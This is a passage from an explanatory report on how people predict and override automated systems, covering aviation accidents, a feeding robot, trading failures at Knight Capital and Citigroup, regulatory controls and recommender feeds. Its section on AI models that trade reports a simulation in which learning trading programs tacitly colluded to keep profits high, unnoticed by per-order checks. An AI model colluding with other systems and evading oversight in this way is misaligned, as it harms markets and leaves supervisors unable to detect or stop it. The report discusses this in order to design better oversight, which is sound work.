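- Seven could not name any way to leave the automatic approach mode after it had locked on to the landing signals, as they might have to do to avoid another aircraft.

Some pilots said afterwards that they would have held the throttles back by hand, and perhaps they would have. But the errors were more frequent and more serious than the surveys had suggested, so pilots probably overestimated how well they knew the system. One remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Routine flying gave them little chance to discover the gaps in their knowledge, because they could manage with a few familiar methods.

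Most automation surprises do no harm. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, who each experienced about three a year. In 90 per cent of cases the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. Of those who said how they discovered their latest surprise, 89 per cent noticed it themselves, while an alerting system warned 7 per cent. These figures leave out any surprise that a pilot never noticed or has forgotten. They also don't show how much time remained when the pilot noticed, which mattered more in the accidents below.

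### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. According to the BEA's final report, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the computers changed to alternate law, in which pulling back on the stick can stall the aircraft. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

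The crew's status display showed a message that the aircraft was in alternate law and had lost protections, and the pilot who wasn't flying read part of it aloud. But the sidestick felt the same as before, so a pilot had to remember how the change affected what pulling back on it would do. Nobody knows whether the pilot flying was relying on normal law's stall protection, but a pilot who had missed the change would have had reason to expect that protection.

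The warnings made the aircraft still harder to understand. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It later stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again. A crew that judged its actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

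The flight director, a display that uses bars to show a pilot where to point the aircraft, added to the confusion because its bars disappeared and returned several times. The BEA thought the bars may have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate. It would probably have been better to keep the bars off until the crew switched them back on, since a display with missing data can mislead more than a blank one.

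However, users can fail to notice that a display has gone blank. In Woods and Sarter's simulator, the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, and its indication vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. A display should therefore indicate that information has gone, and preferably what the pilot can no longer rely on.

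### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the first 737 MAX aircraft had no way to predict what the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) would do, because Boeing did not describe it in their manual. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when one sensor indicated a high angle of attack. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. If the pilot corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

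The aircraft had a working cutoff, a pair of switches between the pilots that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying with a faulty sensor used the switches and continued to Jakarta, trimming the aircraft by hand. They could see that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't, though they didn't know why. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft and, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report, repeatedly corrected the nose-down movements but never used the switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

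A crew could stop MCAS without understanding it, but Boeing had assumed every crew would do so quickly. In its 2019 safety recommendations, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it. In the accidents, that reading also set off a shaking control column and other alerts, which competed for the pilots' attention. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped, but it did not work on most of the aircraft because Boeing's software enabled it only on those with an optional display.

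Telling pilots about MCAS did not prevent a second crash. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing described the function to airlines and reminded crews of the switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser trim. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches, but their aircraft was already far out of trim and flying very fast, and they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They also needed the electric trim to undo what MCAS had done, and the switches had disconnected it. Flight data indicate that electric power to the stabiliser returned shortly before the crash. MCAS then lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

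The switches could stop MCAS but not reverse its effects, so a crew had to foresee its next movement early enough to stop it. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to act only once each time the angle became too high, and to leave pilots enough control to overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator. The new behavior is easier to remember, and a pilot who has forgotten it has more time to recover.

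### What US certification requires

In 2013 the FAA adopted 14 CFR 25.1302, which requires the "operationally-relevant behavior" of equipment that the crew uses to be "predictable and unambiguous". The design must also let the crew "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". Where safety depends on it, controls and displays must make the crew aware of the effects of their own actions.

The rule treats prediction and intervention as separate requirements, which fits what happened in the accidents. On Air France 447, the controls still worked, but the crew didn't understand what the aircraft was doing. The Ethiopian crew identified the stabiliser as the problem and used the right switches, but by then they couldn't return it to a safe position.

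The rule has two gaps for systems that act on inferred intent. It sets no pass mark, such as a share of correct predictions, so the manufacturer and the regulator have to agree on what counts as predictable. It also applies to equipment intended for the crew's use, and the standard is what qualified, trained pilots can do, so it does not clearly cover a background function that nobody is supposed to operate. Yet pilots are unlikely to be able to predict the behaviour of a function that their training leaves out.

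### Feeling in control of a feeding robot

A system that responds to its user can give her a strong sense of control without any explicit command. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) re-examined what people had said in two earlier studies of robots that feed people who have difficulty feeding themselves. One robot's user wore glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that detected chewing and speech, and the robot waited to offer the next bite until she seemed ready. The other robot used a camera to watch for signs of discomfort, and adjusted how fast it approached and how far from the mouth it stopped.

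Seventeen people, two of them with motor impairments, tried the first robot, and 26 people without impairments tried the second. Of the 15 comments on how the first robot responded, 11 described feeling in control because the robot seemed to react to the person. For the second robot, 13 of 15 did. People who tried the second robot did not know that it was adapting, yet many noticed. One said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions."

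Other people found the adapting robots harder to predict. Some preferred a version of the first robot that offered food only when they opened their mouths, because they knew exactly which signal it would respond to. Some preferred a version of the second that never adapted, because it was consistent. When the glasses failed to detect chewing, people had to watch the robot more closely, and some felt they had to keep unnaturally still to avoid triggering it.

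These are shares of relevant comments, not of people, and one researcher sorted the comments from each study. Nobody asked the participants to predict the robot's next movement, so a person who felt able to stop it with a grimace might have been wrong, which would matter if she were choking. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers can combine responsive behaviour with an explicit safety override. This seems wise for any robot that puts food or objects in a person's mouth.

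### Comparing four aids to prediction

| Aid | What it can improve | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Prediction of the next action | What the system will do in later cases |
| Status display | Knowledge of the current mode and target | What that mode will do next, unless the user knows or the display says so |
| Explanation | Understanding of why one result occurred | New cases, unless the user can work out the pattern |
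| Stable rule | Prediction of new cases, without looking at a screen | Whether the result will be the one the user wants |

A preview, such as LookOut's red check mark, relies least on the user's memory. Woods and Sarter's survey suggests that users have trouble predicting what a system will do without one. The 737-300 showed the planned route on a map, but pilots said they could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated. In 25 reports, pilots could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did because they could not picture this path or because the calculation behind it was hidden. Descents are also harder to calculate than turns, so the lack of a preview may not be the only reason for the difficulty.

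Previews work only if the user has time to look and the system then does what it showed. They suit rare actions with serious consequences. Showing an AI agent's plan for approval is one kind of preview, but a long plan can be as tiring to check as a long list of questions.

Status displays suit people who are already watching the system. They should show the consequences of the current mode as well as its name. For example, a cockpit display could add "the aircraft can now stall" to the label "alternate law", so that the pilot knows what to expect as well as which rules apply. An email assistant could likewise show "deleting without asking until 5 pm" instead of "autonomous mode".

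The evidence that explanations help people predict a system is weaker. Neither heatmaps nor bar charts improved predictions in the review study, even though they showed exactly how the program reached its answers. Letting people type in their own sentences and see the result didn't help significantly either, and about a fifth of the people who could do this never did. Explanations can help with other tasks, and Schuff and colleagues cite a study in which they improved people's estimates of whether a program's stock-price predictions were right. They may also help a user find a faulty inference after something has gone wrong, which would make them more useful for correcting a system than for predicting its next action.

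Simple, stable rules are probably the best choice for actions that happen too often to preview. "Never delete anything less than thirty days old" is easy to remember, and the user can apply it to a message that hasn't arrived yet. But a simple rule ignores much of what the system could infer. The toolbar experiment suggests accepting that limitation where mistakes are serious, and using the more accurate but less predictable method where users can ignore its mistakes. A designer can combine the two in one product, for example by using an opaque model to rank messages and a fixed rule to limit which ones the system may delete.

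### Testing whether users can really predict the system

The simplest way to test whether a user can predict a system is to pause it before it acts, ask her what it will do, and compare her answer with what it does. Her score can mislead if, in most of the cases tested, the system does what she would do. Suppose an email assistant handles 95 of 100 messages as the user would and wrongly deletes the other five. If she always predicts that it will do what she would do, she scores 95 per cent without foreseeing any of the wrong deletions.

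The review study avoided this problem by including ten sentences that the program got right and ten that it got wrong, so someone who answered from common sense alone would have scored 50 per cent. A designer should do the same with unusual cases, and report separately how many harmful actions users foresaw. The test also needs enough cases, because a score of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 points with 20 predictions, and still 8 or 9 points with 100.

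Users may score low because the system is inconsistent, not because they misunderstand it. To check, the designer can run the assistant many times on the same message from the same starting state. If it archives the message nine times out of ten and deletes it once, nobody can expect to predict the result more than about 90 per cent of the time. If users score only 60 per cent, a better display or more practice might help. If they already score 85, the designer will have to make the assistant more consistent to raise the score much further.

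Asking users how sure they are of each prediction shows whether their confidence is calibrated. If only 60 per cent of the predictions they call 90 per cent certain come true, they will probably let the system carry on when they should stop it. The perceived predictability questionnaire is a useful second measure. If a new display raises the questionnaire score but not the share of correct predictions, it has made users more confident without good reason.

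Asking users for predictions can also affect the results, because users who expect questions will pay closer attention. Gajos and colleagues avoided asking for predictions partly for this reason. One solution is to question one group throughout and let another work normally, then compare how quickly each group notices and stops an unwanted action. The second group's task should include the distractions of a real failure, such as the alarms missing from Boeing's tests. The system should also run at its normal speed, because a user who can predict its next action when it pauses for her answer may still be too slow to stop that action in normal use.

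## Stopping automated trading before losses spread

A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one warning, so traders who want to override one depend heavily on limits set in advance and on their broker's or the exchange's controls. Regulators have published detailed accounts of three failures, in 2010, 2012 and 2022, in which some of these controls worked and others were missing, badly set or easy to dismiss.

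### What trading programs infer

A fund manager who sells a very large holding in one order will push the price down, so she lets an execution algorithm choose the timing and size of many smaller sales. This is algorithmic trading under the EU's legal definition. *Final Notice* (2024), a decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, quotes that definition, which covers trading where a computer determines such things as the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human intervention.

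Two common kinds of program use trading volume to decide how fast to sell. One spreads the order over the day in line with expected volume, aiming for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). The other sells a fixed share of whatever the market has just traded. Neither method includes a price at which to stop, so if the manager sets no limit, the program keeps selling as though she would accept any price, when she may simply not have expected to need a limit.

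A robo-adviser, a service that invests people's savings automatically, infers how much risk a customer will tolerate. It asks about her age, savings and plans, and often what she would do if her investments fell by a fifth. It then converts her answers into a score and buys a matching mix of shares and bonds. She may be wrong about how she would react to a fall, and she can't easily tell which answers matter. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Tertilt and Scholz, 2018) found that many of the questions robo-advisers asked seemed to have no effect on the customer's risk category.

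A wrong inference about the pace of a sale can cause harm within minutes, whereas a customer has time to correct a wrong risk score because it causes harm over months or years.

### The flash crash of May 2010

At 2:32 pm New York time on 6 May 2010, the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a joint report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The report found that the company's automated selling program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "but without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the staff report, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts in a sale during the previous twelve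 months, when it used manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

A program that sells in proportion to recent trading volume can speed itself up, because its own sales add to that volume. Suppose the target is 9% and each contract the program sells changes hands five times within a minute. The program then sells an extra 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 contracts in the next minute for each one it sold. Those sales also add volume, and the program ends up selling about 1.8 times as fast as it would if it counted only other people's trading. If each contract changed hands twelve times, the pace would keep rising until the order ran out. The staff report describes high-frequency traders passing contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

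By 2:45 pm the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. In the last half-second of the fall, the price dropped 12.75 points on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

The exchange, CME, then automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Its software did this whenever stop orders would move the price more than 6 points. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one such sale can trigger the next. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price. The price steadied, began to rise, and was almost back to its earlier level by 3:08 pm.

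A five-second pause is too short for a person to find out what has gone wrong, but long enough for other programs to place buy orders. The sell program stayed on and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts afterwards. The pause applied only to the E-mini. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 pm, after the pause had ended, to one cent three minutes later. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at least 60 per cent away from their starting prices. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

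### The dispute over the program's role

CME Group (2010) disputed that the program had done much damage. In a statement the day after the staff report came out, it called the sale a legitimate hedge. It said the sale made up less than 5 per cent of all E-mini sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that more than half of the contracts were sold as the price was rising. The second claim matches the staff report's figures, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts is 53 per cent.

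A program can make a small share of all sales but a large share of those that need a buyer who will hold on to the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. The traders who routinely buy and quickly resell never held more than about 6,000 contracts in total. The program sold almost six times as many before the pause, so most of its sales needed buyers willing to hold for longer, and few of those were left by then. High-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern during the crash, which suggests that it could happen without anyone behaving unusually.

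In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) also found the staff's explanation consistent with the data. They thought it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao, a London trader charged in 2015 with placing large orders he meant to cancel, had caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and such orders had almost no effect on later prices.

Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling them as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data, but this idea is tentative, and the pause may have helped to clear the backlog.

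Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer suggestive evidence that trading between markets had broken down. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheap compared with the shares in the index, traders buy the contract and sell the shares, which spreads the selling over many markets. Without these traders, Waddell & Reed's program could sell only to buyers of the E-mini, which was very expensive for the firm. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article, the shares whose prices first differed between markets were also the first to crash.

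A price limit would have helped Waddell & Reed under any of these explanations. An instruction to stop selling if the price fell by, say, 2 per cent would have kept it from selling at the bottom, even if other sellers had still pushed the market down.

### Knight Capital's failed repair

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital received 212 small customer orders and turned them into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of shares. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

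Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough. A few days earlier, Knight had begun installing new code on the eight servers that did this, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares without testing Power Peg again, so when orders with the signal arrived, the eighth server kept sending small orders without stopping.

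Knight had some warning. From about 8:01 am until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural guess since the trouble had started on that code's first day. This left Power Peg on all eight servers, and more orders triggered it.

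Disconnecting Knight's system would have worked whatever the cause of the malfunction, much like the Airbus procedure for frozen sensors. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A broker that disconnects annoys its customers and loses some business, but Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while it stayed connected.

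An automatic limit would have stopped the orders even sooner. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limit, and its figures were delayed when trading was heavy.

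### Citigroup's mistyped basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a London trader at Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion, over 7,000 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the field for the basket's value and saw the expected number. That field normally shows the units multiplied by the price. A data feed was down that morning, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

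At 8:56 am a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could either override the soft warnings or cancel everything, and chose to override without scrolling down. One warning concerned the size of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. A last box then showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

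The FCA's figures account for the whole basket.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them before they left the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| They could still trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares sold before suspension or cancellation | part of 283 | $1.4bn |

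Citigroup's hard blocks in London stopped only orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so they caught 58 of the basket's 349 orders and let the other 291 through. Blocking orders individually makes little sense here, because when that many orders in a basket are impossibly large, the rest are probably wrong too. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup added one there eleven days after the incident.

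Even a $4 billion limit would miss ordinary slips. If the trader had typed one zero too many, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and the system would have shown only soft warnings. A desk that sometimes trades billions can't set its hard limit much lower, so it still needs warnings that people will read. A single warning that "this basket is ten times larger than your usual order" would probably work better than several hundred lines about individual shares.

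The execution algorithm's slowness also limited the damage. The VWAP program spread the sale over the day, so in about 14 minutes it sold less than 1 per cent of the orders it had received. The trader noticed the fast-growing position in a separate risk system at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. Waddell & Reed's program, which followed the market's volume, would have left much less time.

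Nobody else at Citigroup stopped the sale. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds. As European shares fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. Another monitoring team saw only eight of the alerts. It sent an email at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

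One European index fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, and the PRA, Britain's banking supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

### Five layers of override

| Layer | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade block | The broker or trading firm | Before the order reaches the market | Orders already sent |
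| Dismissible alert | The trader | As fast as the trader reads and decides | Anything the trader lets through |
| Kill switch | The trading firm, and often the exchange | Almost at once, after someone has decided to use it | Completed trades |
| Exchange pause | The exchange | Automatically, in a fraction of a second | Earlier trades, and trades on markets that stay open |
| Cancelled trades | The exchange | Usually hours later | Other deals people made because of the trade |

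For a trader, a pre-trade block is a hard limit, like those on an Airbus, while an alert is a soft one. But a block on single orders can't catch a fault that consists of millions of small, ordinary orders. Knight's software needed a limit on the total, applied after it split the orders.

A kill switch halts a system's activity at once, for example by cancelling all its open orders. It doesn't undo completed trades, so Knight would have had to sell off unwanted shares even if someone had pressed a switch in the first minute. Stopping can also interrupt useful trades. Citigroup's trader was selling shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, and once the orders were cancelled, the bank had to work out how much risk it still carried. A firm should decide in advance what happens to a half-finished hedge.

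Since 2010, exchanges have extended their pauses to individual shares. Under the US limit up-limit down system, a share can't trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. SIFMA (2020), the trade association of the US securities industry, gives the usual widths as 5, 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the share's price. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share on all markets for five minutes. These pauses address the gap that let Accenture's shares fall to a cent after the E-mini pause.

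Exchanges can cancel trades after they are made, but they reserve this for extreme prices. In the flash crash, an investor who sold at 60 per cent below the earlier price got the shares back, while one who sold at 55 per cent below did not. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the affected stocks. Exchanges have good reason to be strict, because someone who bought shares from Knight may already have resold them and would have to find replacements. If traders expected exchanges to cancel any trade made by mistake, they would also be less willing to buy in a falling market, when buyers are most needed.

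### The US and EU rules

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (November 2010) sets out the main American rule, Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including when customers use the broker's connection. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or are erroneous because of their price, size or duplication. It must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the limits itself, so customers can't switch them off.

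The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months earlier, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The rule lets each broker set its own limits. This makes sense because a limit that suits a pension fund would stop a small investor's mistakes far too late, but it also allows limits that are too high to be useful. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, covers the rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), and FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists among the findings that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit limits.

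The EU's rules are more detailed. Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, requires firms that use trading programs to have effective controls, and a 2017 regulation specifies what these must include. A firm must be able to cancel all its open orders on every exchange at once, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". It must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages. It must also limit how many times a program can repeat the same strategy before it shuts down and waits for a designated person to restart it, a control well suited to the kind of fault Knight had. Alerts must reach the people monitoring trades within five seconds, though Citigroup's experience suggests that fast alerts are not much use if nobody is responsible for responding to them.

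The same regulation lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must check the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader who made the mistake can't override the block alone. This seems a good compromise between a limit that nobody can get past and one that a tired person can dismiss with a click. Someone selling shares can usually wait for another department to check the decision, though an aircraft crew could not.

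In 2024 the EU amended MiFID II to tighten the rules on trading pauses, and member states had until September 2025 to adopt the changes. Exchanges must now be able to halt trading in an emergency as well as after a large price movement, and must publish the principles behind their settings. This should make pauses easier for traders to predict.

### AI models that trade

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 5 per cent. The other four had lost about 30 to 63 per cent, with GPT-5 last. One short run in a volatile market can't separate skill from luck, and newer models have replaced all six. But the contest shows that different models can produce very different results from the same task and starting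 money, which makes it hard for a customer to predict what any one of them will do.

A halt may also help little if trading programs do harm without visibly malfunctioning. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 working paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated trading programs that learned by trial and error. The programs learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which kept profits higher for all of them, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. A pre-trade block would not catch this, because no single order would look wrong. A supervisor would have to compare many programs' behaviour over a long period, and it isn't obvious which program to stop.

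US supervisors have begun to address AI agents more generally. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA suggested that brokers may need new ways to oversee autonomous agents, including tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can reach. For an agent that trades, older controls such as limits on total losses or order size are a good place to start. They work outside the model, so they don't depend on anyone understanding why the model is trading.

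### When people adjust or override a forecast

Investors can also override a program that is working well. The best-known experiments on why people do this concern forecasts of exam results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how well school students had done in a maths test, and paid them more for accurate answers. People could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

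Only about a third of people chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second study, the share rose from about half to about seven in ten when people could make adjustments. Whether the limit was 2, 5 or 10 points made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily much. Those who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

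Adjusting a computer's forecast by hand may not improve it. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies whose staff could change the computer's figures. At three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. One likely reason is that staff made large changes when they had information that wasn't in the computer's forecast, such as a planned promotion, and small ones out of habit.

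These two results support different designs. Allowing only small adjustments encourages people to use a good model with little loss in performance, but it also blocks the large corrections that are most likely to be right. One solution is to let users make small changes freely but ask them to give a reason for large ones. Their reasons also give the designer a record of what the model has missed.

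Evidence from real investors is less encouraging about overrides. In *Human–Robot Interaction* (2021), Ge, Zheng and colleagues studied customers of an online lending platform who could let a robo-adviser choose loans for them. Customers changed how much they used it in response to its recent results, and these interventions often led to worse returns. Those who had suffered more defaults when choosing loans themselves had the most to gain from the robo-adviser, but were less likely to use it at all.

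Robo-advice doesn't help everyone equally. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, examined a tool that proposed portfolios to customers of an Indian broker. Customers who had owned fewer than five stocks spread their money more widely and did better after they began using it. Those who had owned more than ten traded more but did no better, so an experienced investor may lose nothing by ignoring such a tool.

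Overrides are probably most expensive when they follow a sharp fall. Suppose a customer's $10,000 shrinks to $8,000 and she tells her robo-adviser to sell everything. The market rises 10 per cent before she buys again, then recovers fully. She ends up with about $9,090, while a customer who did nothing has $10,000 again. Selling would have saved her money if the market had kept falling, but people who sell in a panic have little reason to think they can predict whether a fall will continue.

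A robo-adviser can respect her authority without treating every instruction the same way. If she tells it to stop trading, it should stop at once, because a pause of a day or two rarely costs a long-term saver much. Selling everything is a new trade with its own consequences, including tax. Before selling, the service can show her what she would be selling and what share of her savings it represents, and ask whether she needs the money soon or has become less willing to take risks. If she insists, it should carry out the sale. Her answer would also help it correct the risk score that put her in an unsuitable portfolio.

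## Letting users correct what a recommender infers

Customers tell a robo-adviser how much risk they are willing to take, but social media users are seldom asked what they want to see. The recommender infers it and revises its inferences as they scroll. A user who keeps getting videos she doesn't want has to find out what the system has inferred, change it, and keep her later behaviour from reversing the change.

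### How clicks and skips become a ranking

Most feeds go through roughly the same steps each time the user opens or refreshes them:

1. The recommender gathers candidate posts or videos, some from accounts she follows and some from elsewhere.
2. A model trained on many people's past behaviour estimates how likely she is to react to each one in various ways, such as liking it or watching to the end.
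3. A formula combines these estimates into a single score, using weights that the designers chose.
4. The recommender sorts the candidates by score, often applies extra rules for variety, and shows the top few.
5. It records what she does with them, including what she skips, and uses this in its next estimates.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the user reactions that recommenders predict. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

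Suppose a video app gives 1 point for a full viewing, 3 for a like and 5 for a comment, multiplies each by its estimated probability and adds the results. For one user, a skiing video has a 50 per cent chance of a full viewing, 10 per cent of a like and 2 per cent of a comment, so it scores 0.90. A bread-making video has chances of 60, 6 and 2 per cent, so it scores 0.88 and ranks below the skiing video. The user then likes a different baking video. If this raises her estimated chance of liking the bread video to 7 per cent, its score rises to 0.91 and it moves to the top. If the chance rises only to 6.5 per cent, the order stays the same. She sees the order but not the scores, so she can't tell whether her like had no effect or raised the bread video's score too little to change the order.

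Her like also changes scores she wasn't thinking about. The model learns from what people with similar histories went on to watch, so liking a baking video may lead to videos about kitchen gadgets. New videos also keep arriving and competing with the rest. The effect of her like may take time to appear. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), the researchers gave test accounts some initial interests and then waited a day for the recommender to take them into account. Some of the variation is random. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues gave several TikTok accounts identical viewing histories and did not expect identical feeds.

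The overall direction of recommendations is much easier to predict. Kaplan and colleagues had one account search for cooking videos, watch 25 of them, and then watch every cooking video that appeared in its feed. Of the next 200 videos, 89 were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. A user can therefore predict that watching cooking videos will bring more of them, but not which videos will be on the next page.

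### Why behaviour can misreport what people want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps, and the host assumes he wants more, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. If he had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The paper assumes that the platform, like the host, wants only what is best for its users, and that its mistakes come from how it interprets their behaviour.

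In the paper's model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability p, an item in the feed appeals to the impulsive side and she continues to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q, so it wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average. Once the reflective side has had enough, the impulsive side keeps her there for another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average.

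Suppose q is 0.9, so she wants ten items. Each of the ten is worth 2 to her, and any further items are worth nothing. Every item takes time she could have spent on something else worth 1.

| p | Items she wanted | Extra items | Average session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

As the content becomes harder to resist, sessions get longer and do the user less good. A platform that measured only session length would count the first two increases in p as improvements. At p = 0.95, a typical visit would leave her worse off, so if she can foresee this, she stops opening the app. This may explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

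Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0.5 and the app finds better material, so that she wants 18 items, the average session is again 19 items long but worth 17 to her instead of 1. The platform can't tell these cases apart by session length.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's reflective preferences as their real ones. That seems reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but what people say they want can also mislead. A user may ask for documentaries because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches them. A platform that records only behaviour can't detect when what she says she wants differs from what she watches, so nothing prompts it to ask her which is right.

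### When clicks outvote a stated preference

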